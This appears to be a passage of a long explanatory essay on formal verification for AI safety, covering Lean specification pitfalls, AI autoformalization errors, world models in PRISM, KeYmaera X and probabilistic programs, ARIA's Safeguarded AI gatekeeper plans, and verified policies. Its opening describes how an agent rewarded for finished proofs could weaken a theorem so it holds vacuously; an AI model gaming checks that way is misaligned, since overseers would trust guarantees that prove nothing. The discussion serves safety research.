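A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI translators. The original text deliberately included the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including 51. The same would happen if someone changed `inflow < 3` to `inflow < 0` in the tank theorem. No natural number is below 0, so Lean would accept the theorem for every policy, even one that never opens the valve. An agent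 rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to make such a change.

Sometimes the theorem checked in Lean is different from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena reports that of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume that the result in the title was checked.

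Even an expert may need a long time to read a formal statement. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and considers the successful proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. For a famous theorem, a proof is some evidence of this, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. A proof is much weaker evidence that a controller's specification is right, because a mistake there can just as easily weaken the requirement and make the proof easier.

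### Translating prose into Lean

If AI could translate every requirement faithfully, people would not have to read the formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that current systems are far from this. In one test they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The successful check therefore did not show whether the argument they had written was valid.

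Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the prose proof still needs human review. Engineers face the same problem if they approve a component after reading an AI's explanation of why it is safe, because the proof checker may have checked a different argument.

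Making a function total can hide the fact that the value it is meant to return does not exist. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number with some property. If no number has the property, n does not exist. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set, just as Lean defines 5/0 as 0. Lean can then prove theorems about an n that does not exist. An engineer who defined "the first step at which the tank overflows" this way would get 0 both for a tank that never overflows and for one that overflows at once. A function that returns either a number or an explicit "none" would distinguish the two cases.

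Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can determine, for every definition of this kind, whether n exists. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a method to decide whether an equation has whole-number solutions. The result holds even for a program that could solve the halting problem. This limit applies to a translator that must handle every possible text. It matters less in practice, because a person can still check whether one particular definition makes sense.

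A more immediate concern is how often AI systems make errors when translating mathematical statements into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested this. According to Tolmach and Klaus, 89.5% of one agent's graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. AI review does not reliably catch these errors. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books and could not find a statement without a fatal error.

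Two other methods may help people check that a formal statement says what they intended. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into formal language, back into prose, and into formal language again, then use a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A disagreement reveals an error, but agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake twice. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes using fixed rules to turn formal statements into readable prose, so that people can review them without reading code, though someone still has to compare that prose with what they wanted.

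### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on trust in proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, and use the result in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They saw no reason why anyone should believe it. They also expected specifications of real systems to be as long and error-prone as the programs.

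Leslie Lamport replied to the 1979 critique that same year, arguing that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that a general election can't settle the matter. Proof assistants have since made his argument much stronger. Nobody has to read a proof of millions of lines if several independent checkers accept it, and one of those checkers now has a correctness proof of its own. The critique looks wrong about the reliability of long, unread proofs.

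The argument by De Millo and colleagues, that people come to trust a proof by checking and using it, holds up better for everything else in the trusted base. The false disproof of Collatz lasted only three days, partly because it was sensational and experts immediately wanted to know how it worked. A false proof about a valve controller might have attracted no readers. Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy largely because many people have checked and used them. Informal rules are also developing for AI-written proofs. In a Lean community discussion, Rute (2025) advises that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, so people soon stop thinking it is worth their time.

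Specifications for ordinary software rarely get this kind of attention. Fedorin adds that whether a specification serves its purpose depends on the world outside the program, which makes it hard for any programming language to help.

### Which of these risks does a smaller language reduce?

Writing components in a smaller language helps most by reducing how much of the compiler and runtime must be trusted. The overflow behind the ZIP file and the wrapped reference count were both faults in managing memory. A policy written in the tank's small rule language only compares a level with fixed limits, so it needs no memory manager. The language's compiler could be short enough for one person to read, or for an agent to verify completely.

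Even when the component is a tiny policy, a proof checked by Lean can use every feature of Lean's logic, including the nested types behind the Collatz forgery, so the whole kernel must still be trusted. Reducing this risk requires a simpler form of proof as well as a simpler component. For the tank, the proof certificate could be just the number 7. A checker would confirm that the starting level is at most 7, that 7 is at most 10, and that none of the 24 cases leads above 7. Several people could each write such a checker in an afternoon, in different languages, and compare the results. More complicated components need richer certificates and larger checkers.

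A small language can make a specification shorter, but it can't reveal omissions. A perfectly checked policy is still unsafe if the requirement should have been "at most 9" or the world model is wrong.

Using a smaller language can even increase the risk of bugs in the code around it. The rule language cannot read a sensor or move a valve, so someone has to write that code in another language. A smaller verified language needs more of this connecting code, and Fonseca and colleagues found 11 of their 16 bugs in such code. Developers who choose a very small language for the policy should therefore use some of the effort they save to test or verify the code around it.

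## Could a world model be written in a checkable language?

Engineers can write almost any world model in a checkable language, because the program only has to compute what happens in one step. Making that step match reality is much harder, and no termination checker or proof assistant can help with it. How hard it is depends on what is being modeled. A board game has written rules and a water tank follows known physics, but nobody has equations that predict what a person will do next.

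### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the tank example, Lean is the verifier. The AI system can be unreadable, as long as the verifier can establish that the system's outputs meet the specification.

The guarantee doesn't have to be a proof that harm is impossible. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

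| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: a panel of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
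| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1: improvised tests | 4: fuzzing; 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough to read |

One system can mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of a robot's motors and a cruder one of the people around it. The long AI-written proofs of 2026 reach level 9 for software. The level a world model can reach depends largely on whether its world is finite, continuous or uncertain, and each kind of world has its own languages for describing it.

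### Finite worlds in PRISM

Suppose the tank's valve sometimes sticks. When the policy opens it, it drains 3 units with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. A Markov decision process can describe this tank. It lists the possible states, the choices available in each, and the probability of each next state after a choice. PRISM, a checking tool from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, has a small language for such processes:

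```prism
mdp
module tank
  level : [0..11] init 0;
  [] level<=5 -> (level'=level);
  [] level<=5 -> (level'=level+1);
  [] level<=5 -> (level'=level+2);
  [] level>=6 & level<=10 -> 0.9:(level'=level-3) + 0.1:(level'=level);
  [] level>=6 & level<=10 -> 0.9:(level'=level-2) + 0.1:(level'=min(level+1,11));
  [] level>=6 & level<=10 -> 0.9:(level'=level-1) + 0.1:(level'=min(level+2,11));
  [] level=11 -> (level'=11);
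endmodule
```

Level 11 stands for any overflow. Lines that start with the same condition are alternatives, one for each inflow of 0, 1 or 2. The model gives no probabilities for the inflow. This is called nondeterminism, and it means that the result has to hold for every possible pattern of inflow. An engineer can then ask for the highest probability of an overflow within six steps:

```text
Pmax=? [ F<=6 level=11 ]
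```

PRISM can work this out backwards from the last step. With one step left, the tank can overflow only from level 9 or 10, and only if the valve sticks, so the probability from those levels is 0.1. With two steps left at level 7, an inflow of 2 leads to level 6 with probability 0.9 and to level 9 with probability 0.1. The tank can't overflow from level 6 in one step, so the result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After six rounds, the answer for an empty tank is also 0.01. In the worst case, the water reaches level 7 in four steps, and then the valve sticks twice.

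Over ten steps the risk rises to about 2.5%. With no time limit it is 100%, because under the worst inflow the valve will eventually stick twice at a bad moment. A useful specification for this tank therefore has to include a time limit. The same calculation can compare policies. Opening the valve at level 3 instead of 6 lowers the six-step risk from 1% to 0.01%, because the valve then has to stick four times in a row.

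Every variable in PRISM has a fixed, finite range, and no command contains a loop, so each step is total. Engineers therefore have to round continuous quantities, and the number of states multiplies with each added variable. For example, ten independent tanks with 12 levels each have about 62 billion combined states.

### Continuous motion in KeYmaera X

Real water doesn't rise in whole units once per step. Hybrid programs mix the discrete decisions of a controller with differential equations, which describe how quantities change at every instant. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant from André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, checks proofs about them in a logic called differential dynamic logic. The tank becomes:

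```text
0 ≤ level ≤ 10 →
[ ( flow := *; ?(0 ≤ flow ≤ 2);
    ( ?(level ≤ 8); drain := 0  ∪  drain := 3 );
    t := 0;
    { level' = flow − drain, t' = 1 & level ≥ 0 & t ≤ 1 }
  )* ] level ≤ 10
```

`flow := *` sets `flow` to any number, and the test after it discards runs in which that number isn't between 0 and 2. The sign `∪` marks a choice. The controller may shut the valve only if the level is at most 8, and it may open it at any time. In the braces, the level changes at the rate "inflow minus drain" for at most one unit of time, and then the controller decides again. The star repeats everything any number of times. With the square brackets, the formula means that the level is at most 10 after every possible run.

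The proof uses the invariant that the level is at most 10, and it has two cases. If the valve is shut, the level started at 8 or less and rises by at most 2. If the valve is open, the level falls. The proof covers every controller that opens the valve above level 8 and decides at least once per unit of time, including the policy that opens it at 6.

The condition after `&` restricts which motions the model allows, and it is easy to misuse. If an engineer added `level ≤ 10` there, KeYmaera X would ignore every motion that leads to an overflow. This is the continuous version of capping the result of `step` at 10.

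The tank's equation has a simple solution, but many equations in engineering don't. For those, one can sometimes prove instead that the motion never points outwards at the edge of the safe region. Someone still has to find a suitable region, just as people have to find invariants for ordinary programs. The remaining step is to check inequalities between real numbers. An algorithm can always do this in principle, but the time it needs can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. KeYmaera X uses outside solvers for this arithmetic, so they are part of the trusted base.

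A hybrid program describes a set of possible motions rather than computing one, so nobody can simply run it like a Lean function. There is also no procedure that can prove every true statement about hybrid programs. Hybrid programs have still been useful on real designs. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used the previous version of the tool to prove when the advice of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for airliners, is safe. They compared their theorem with the version of ACAS X then in development and found cases where the two didn't match.

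### Probabilistic programs and when they finish

PRISM needs to be told each probability, but often an engineer wants to infer one from observations. A probabilistic program makes random choices and then conditions on what someone has observed. Suppose that 1% of pipes are faulty, and that a flow alarm sounds for 95% of faulty pipes and 2% of good ones:

```text
faulty := flip(0.01)
alarm  := if faulty then flip(0.95) else flip(0.02)
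observe alarm = true
return faulty
```

The probability that a pipe is faulty and the alarm sounds is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and the probability that it is good and the alarm sounds is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or about 32%.

This program has no loops and only two random choices, so a computer can list all four cases and finish. With 50 independent yes-or-no choices, it would have to list about a million billion. A program that loops, flipping a coin until it gets heads, finishes with probability 1, but no fixed number of flips is certain to be enough, so a termination checker for a total language has to reject it. Other programs finish with probability 1 but take infinitely many steps on average, such as one that simulates a walker stepping left or right at random until reaching home. Deciding whether a program finishes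 with probability 1 is harder than Turing's halting problem.

Inference may never finish, even if the program does. The simplest method runs the program repeatedly and keeps only the runs that match the observation. Here one run in 34 matches. If the observation is impossible under the model, the method never returns a result. Other methods stop after a fixed number of samples and return an estimate. With 10,000 independent samples from the right distribution, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true probability at least 95% of the time. Many practical methods draw samples that depend on one another, and their accuracy is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The difference between these two kinds of guarantee is the difference between level 6 and level 8 or 9 on the verifier scale.

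A total language can handle all this with fuel, which here is a limit on the number of samples. The proof then has to cover the error in the estimate and the case where no sample matches.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a promising way to describe an AI system's world and suggest having language models write them. They expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty.

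### Why an accurate step is hard to write

Totality only requires a function to return some answer for each state and action. A function that returns the tank's current level unchanged is total and passes every termination check, but it predicts almost nothing. The right answer has to come from knowledge of the world, and small errors add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

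In a world with exact rules, a program can avoid this decay. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to predict such a world. When the language model wrote the rules as code once, and the code passed verification, the code predicted every step of a 20-step run correctly. When the language model predicted each next state directly, the first error came after 2.3 steps on average.

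### World models written by language models

Since 2024, researchers have had language models write world models as ordinary programs. They usually give the language model a description of an environment and a few recorded runs, test the resulting program against those runs, and return any errors for correction. A planner then uses the finished program to search for good actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that this approach is appealing because the language model only writes the code, so anyone can inspect, rerun or verify the program separately.

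Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that writes a Python program from its own experience. The program must fit what the agent has seen and be optimistic, meaning that it allows some plan to reach a reward. This optimism pushes the agent to explore. In grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error.

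In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried a broader set of 18 environments, from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated humanoid. Their method, GIF-MCTS, searches a tree of partial programs and repeatedly prompts the language model to extend, improve or repair one. It used about ten recorded runs per environment, of at most 100 steps each. Programs written by GPT-4 Turbo predicted 91% of outcomes correctly in environments with discrete actions, such as "left" or "right", but only 40% in those with continuous actions, most of which involve physics.

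The researchers also measured how well a planner performed with each program, on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches a planner that uses the true environment. The scores were 0.81 and 0.26. The planner scores were lower than the programs' accuracy partly because the programs often mispredicted when an episode ends. Endings are rare in the recorded data, but the reward often comes at the end. In a simplified fantasy game, a program with 71% accuracy scored 0.31, and one with 100% accuracy scored 1.

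All 18 environments were deterministic and fully visible. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, moved on to two Atari games, in which the outcome isn't fully predictable. They replaced the single large program with hundreds of small ones, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Each program has a weight, which rises or falls with how well it fits the data, and the system multiplies their weighted predictions together. The learner saw fewer than 1,000 frames of each game, less than a minute of play, and then trained for at most 3,000 steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, served as a comparison:

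| Agent | Steps of training | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | up to 3,000 | −12 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | up to 3,000 | −17 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17 | 0 |

In Pong the score is the difference in points, so PoE-World still lost, but by less than the other agents with little training. In Montezuma's Revenge it was the only agent to collect the first key. Its model of that game was more than 4,000 lines long, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and wrongly let the player fly around the map. The longer model still predicted the complete next scene correctly on only 31% of test frames. PoE-World also learned from a list of objects rather than the screen image. The list came from a detector, which the researchers had to repair by hand for each game.

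### A perfect test score and a losing model

Board and card games suit this approach better because they have written rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate the rules of ten games into Python. They invented four of the games for the study so that they couldn't be in the model's training data. Half of the ten had hidden information, as poker does, and for these the model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. A planner using these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes training small language models to write such programs.

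Lehrach and colleagues keep correcting a program until it predicts every recorded transition or the budget runs out. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed that a program can pass this test and still be bad for planning. The experiment used a small war game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule scored 100% on random games that happened not to trigger it. A planner using that program won only 40% of its games against a planner with the correct rules, while an equal opponent would have won about half.

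The probability that N random games all miss a rule is (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the chance that one game triggers it. For this rule, it is 60% with 20 games and 8% with 100. More games help, but no practical test of this kind would catch a rule that matters once in a million random games. Even when given more example transitions, the language model translated the rules it was given but never worked out the missing one. In a game built to show the problem at its worst, a function for guessing hidden states passed 8,156 checks without an error and lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

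This is a serious safety problem because a planner searches for unusual states that its model rates highly, and some of them rate highly only because the model is wrong. An error rate measured on random behaviour can't be used as ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula if the policy then steers toward states where the model is wrong. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a similar failure in physical worlds, where a program can fit single steps well and still have the wrong form of motion. Its method first chooses a general form for the motion by testing alternatives, then fits that form's parameters to runs of several steps.

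### What a total language would change

Nearly all these programs are unrestricted Python, so a generated model can crash or hang when the planner calls it. Aguilar Martín's planner has a fallback move for when the function that guesses hidden states fails. A total language would prevent these crashes and hangs. Moving a piece or dealing a card needs only loops over a board or a deck, so these steps should be easy to write in a total language. Guessing hidden cards is harder, because a simple program might keep dealing random hands until one fits, and it would need fuel to limit the number of tries.

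More importantly, people or agents could prove facts about the model. For a card game, they could prove that no action creates or loses a card. Such a proof covers the rare states that random tests miss. It could not have revealed the missing tie-break, though, because a game without that rule is still consistent. A total language might even hide such a gap, because the checker would accept a careless default such as "draw".

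Researchers had earlier tried restricted languages designed for world models. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that these performed well on benchmarks designed together with the language. They also found that language models wrote plain Python much better than probabilistic programs, presumably because the training data contains far more Python. That was in 2025, before agents were writing hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, so Python's advantage has probably shrunk. None of these experiments had a language model write the same world in both Python and a total language, so the size of any benefit from using a total language is unknown.

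### ARIA's search for one language

PRISM, hybrid programs and probabilistic programs each cover part of what an engineer needs to model. A power grid, for example, combines switches, continuous currents, random demand and human operators. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme called Safeguarded AI, first led by Dalrymple, to build a common language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Another strand would have trained AI systems to use that language. The programme's goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

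In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications for its next phase closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that ARIA did so because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that the selection would have produced no successful team. The programme decided to widen its toolkit instead, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites.

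*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by its new director, Nora Ammann, confirms that £18 million went from machine learning to tooling. It describes a more ambitious language than any discussed so far. States would not have to be finite, discrete or describable by a finite list of numbers. Change could be deterministic, random or nondeterministic. The language would distinguish risks with known probabilities from risks to which nobody can assign one. A specification could limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing, and a model could include neural networks. Ammann wants existing modelling languages to become special cases of this language that people can combine, and bases this on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

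A language this expressive can describe far more worlds than PRISM, but automatic methods can answer fewer questions about them. Much of the programme's plan therefore depends on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For a system that should settle, such as a power grid after a fault, the certificate can be a function that works like stored energy. If the function decreases along every possible motion, the system must settle. An AI can search for such a function, and a simple checker can confirm that it decreases.

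Ammann's two reasons for starting with cybersecurity are that AI is making attacks more dangerous and that DARPA's helicopter and quadcopter trials had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled hackers, although the proofs took too much work to scale. The programme also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and now aims to make society more resilient instead. Starting with cybersecurity also avoids much of the difficulty with world models, because most of the "world" in a proof about a firewall is a network protocol and a processor, which people designed and documented. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still lists energy, medicine and climate models among its later applications.

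### Can models of people and biology be accurate enough?

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, makes the central objection that adding a world model only moves the safety problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. The speaker, who maintains a testing tool that about a million developers use, would rather spend that effort directly on working out what could go wrong.

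The talk's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences proved safe for humans. The speaker estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics point out that biology is far from having the models such proofs would need. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

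Supporters reply that a safety model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that the possibilities it allows include everything that can really happen. To rule out new viruses, one might reject every sequence that codes for a protein able to help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover toxins or other ways of causing harm. A simpler option is a list of permitted sequences, approved by a biosafety board. A short total program can check whether a sequence is on the list, but the board then has to make all the biological judgements.

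Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people. A model can allow any action within certain limits instead of predicting what someone will do, but a system checked against such a model has to be very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian is standing two metres from a car's lane. Running at 3 metres per second, they could be in the lane in two thirds of a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is driving at about 17 km/h or less, even with instant reactions. The car would have to crawl past every pavement for us to prove that it is always stationary before anyone can step in front of it. To drive normally, it has to assume that people rarely do this, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption being right.

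Nobody has proposed useful limits on how people might respond to what a chatbot writes. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI generally accept this and recommend the approach for power grids, supply chains and other well-understood systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. But those models may not be enough for a safety proof. Such an AI only needs to predict the result of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's model can also be a neural network that nobody understands, whereas the world model in a guarantee should be auditable.

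Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model those assumptions are at least written down. Written assumptions can be monitored, and if the readings stop matching the model, the monitor can switch control to a simpler backup system. One critic objects that anyone with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. But even the proof about the tank depends on an assumption about the inflow, which a flow meter can check.

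## Could a policy be written as a checkable program?

Programmers can write almost any policy as a total function, even a neural network, because one pass through a network is a fixed series of multiplications and additions. But a Lean file with a billion unexplained numbers would pass the termination checker and be no easier to check for safety than the original network. A more useful program would be short and regular enough for a solver or a person to work out what it will do, and would not perform much worse than the network.

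Policies written as checkable programs exist for small tasks with clearly described inputs. Language models now write programs that often beat StarCraft II's hardest built-in opponent, although winning games doesn't show that a program is safe. For recognising everyday objects in photographs, no readable program is nearly as accurate as a neural network.

### Optimal decisions in Idris

One way to get a checkable policy is to compute it from a world model, using a program that comes with a proof that its answer is the best one. Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions*, did this in Idris for problems with a fixed number of decisions. Anyone who uses their theory starts by describing the problem with types. In slightly simplified form:

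```idris
State  : (t : Nat) -> Type
Ctrl   : (t : Nat) -> State t -> Type

Policy : (t : Nat) -> Type
Policy t = (x : State t) -> Ctrl t x
```

`State t` contains the situations that can occur at step t. `Ctrl t x` contains the actions, called controls, available at step t in state x. A policy must return an available control for every state. If we define the tank's controls so that "shut" isn't available at levels 9 and 10, the compiler rejects every policy that shuts the valve at those levels.

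The user also supplies a reward for each step and a transition function, which gives the possible next states. A policy sequence contains one policy per step. The program finds the best sequence by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works towards the first, as PRISM did for the sticking valve.

Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, give a toy climate problem that we can solve by hand. The world is in a good or a bad state, and at each step someone chooses low or high emissions. Low emissions keep a good world good, and high emissions keep a bad world bad. High emissions in a good world, or low emissions in a bad one, can lead to either state. Low emissions earn 3 if the step ends in the good state and 1 if it ends in the bad one, while high emissions earn 2 or 0 respectively. The aim is to maximize the worst possible total.

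| Decisions left | State | Worst total with low emissions | Worst total with high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 3 | smaller of 2 and 0 = 0 |
| 1 | Bad | smaller of 3 and 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Good | 3 + 3 = 6 | smaller of 2 + 3 and 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 | Bad | smaller of 3 + 3 and 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

With one decision left, low emissions are better in both states, so the good state is worth 3 and the bad state 1. With two decisions left, we add each of these values to the reward for the step that leads to that state. Low emissions are again better in both states, with a guaranteed total of 6 from the good state and 2 from the bad one. Two states and two controls allow four policies per step, so a ten-step problem has over a million policy sequences. Backward induction finds the best one with 20 comparisons.

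Idris has checked a proof that backward induction always returns an optimal sequence of policies, one that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose we already have the best policies for the last n steps, and take any sequence for n + 1 steps. Replacing its last n policies with the best ones cannot lower its value, and neither can then replacing its first policy with the best choice for that position. The result is the sequence that backward induction builds, so no other sequence beats it. The program and proof are written in the same language, so if a change to the program breaks the proof, the code no longer compiles.

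Writing the proof exposed an assumption that informal treatments often skip, which is that the decision maker can always take enough further steps. In one example, a decision maker moves between five columns, a to e, by at most one column per step, and only column e is open at step 3. Anyone who starts in column a can get no further than d by then and is stuck. The full theory therefore restricts policies to states from which enough further steps are possible.

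The method also requires the number of decisions to be known in advance, which excludes games like noughts and crosses, and each control can have only finitely many possible outcomes. According to Brede and Botta, researchers have used the theory to study how uncertainty affects the best emission policies, and then solar radiation management when the climate may have tipping points. As with the tank, the theorem covers only the model and rewards the researchers chose.

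### Brede and Botta's correction

The theorem also had a less obvious gap. It defined the value of a policy sequence as the result that backward induction itself computes by combining the possible outcomes into one number at every step. A decision maker usually wants instead to add up the rewards along each complete course of events, then combine the totals once.

Both calculations give the same answer for the worst case, but they can differ for a plain average. Suppose the toy world starts in the good state and the policies choose high, then low, then high emissions. The five possible courses of events have totals of 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1, which average 4.2. Averaging at every step gives 4.25, because it gives the two possible results of the first decision equal weight, although one leads to two courses and the other to three. If the user adds outcomes instead of averaging them, the result is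 21 over all the courses and 13 step by step. When the calculations differ, backward induction could return a policy that isn't the best by the user's intended measure.

Brede and Botta proved that the two calculations agree under three conditions:

- A single certain outcome keeps its own value.
- Combining outcomes in groups and then combining the results gives the same answer as combining them all at once.
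- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the answer.

Expected value, worst case and best case meet all of these conditions. The plain average fails the condition about groups, although the original theory allowed it.

The original theorem was true, but its specification described what the algorithm computes instead of what people want from it. Researchers found the mismatch by comparing the specification with the textbook definition.

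### CertRL and problems without a last step

Many controllers have no last decision to work backwards from. Textbooks handle this by discounting, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly improves all the guesses, using the same kind of comparison as the climate table. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first machine-checked proof, in Coq, that this process converges to the values of the best policy.

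The main step of the proof shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. If that factor is 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds. CertRL also covers policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. CertRL shows that an improvement never lowers the value of any state, and a finite problem has only finitely many policies, so the process must end.

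These are proofs about mathematical descriptions of the algorithms. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) used Isabelle to produce the first verified solvers that people can run, and corrected a mistake in a textbook proof. The solvers can handle planning problems with millions of transitions, and they run faster when an unverified program does the repeated calculations and the verified one does only the last round. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler (2024) added a method for problems whose states consist of several variables, where listing every combination soon becomes impossible.

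All these solvers need a world model with known probabilities. Engineers who don't have one often train a neural network by trial and error instead, but a proof about the training algorithm shows little about what the trained network does.

### VIPER turns a network into a decision tree

In 2018 two research groups tried to get the benefits of both approaches by training a network and then using it to produce a simpler program. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama chose decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, and ends with an action. The tank's small rule language describes trees of this kind, so a total language accepts them easily.

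Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record what it does in each state.
2. Fit a decision tree to a sample of the records, chosen so that states where a wrong action costs the most appear most often.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that performs best.

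Step 3 is needed because a tree's mistakes lead to states the network never visits. The weighting in step 2 keeps the tree small. In Pong, most moves hardly matter while the ball is far away, but a bad move when the ball is near the paddle loses a point. With weighting, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions) played Atari Pong perfectly, while the older method needed 7,967 nodes.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers proved about the tree |
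|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | At five sample states, small changes to the inputs don't change the action |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, in simplified physics |
| Running as a simulated half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No safety property |

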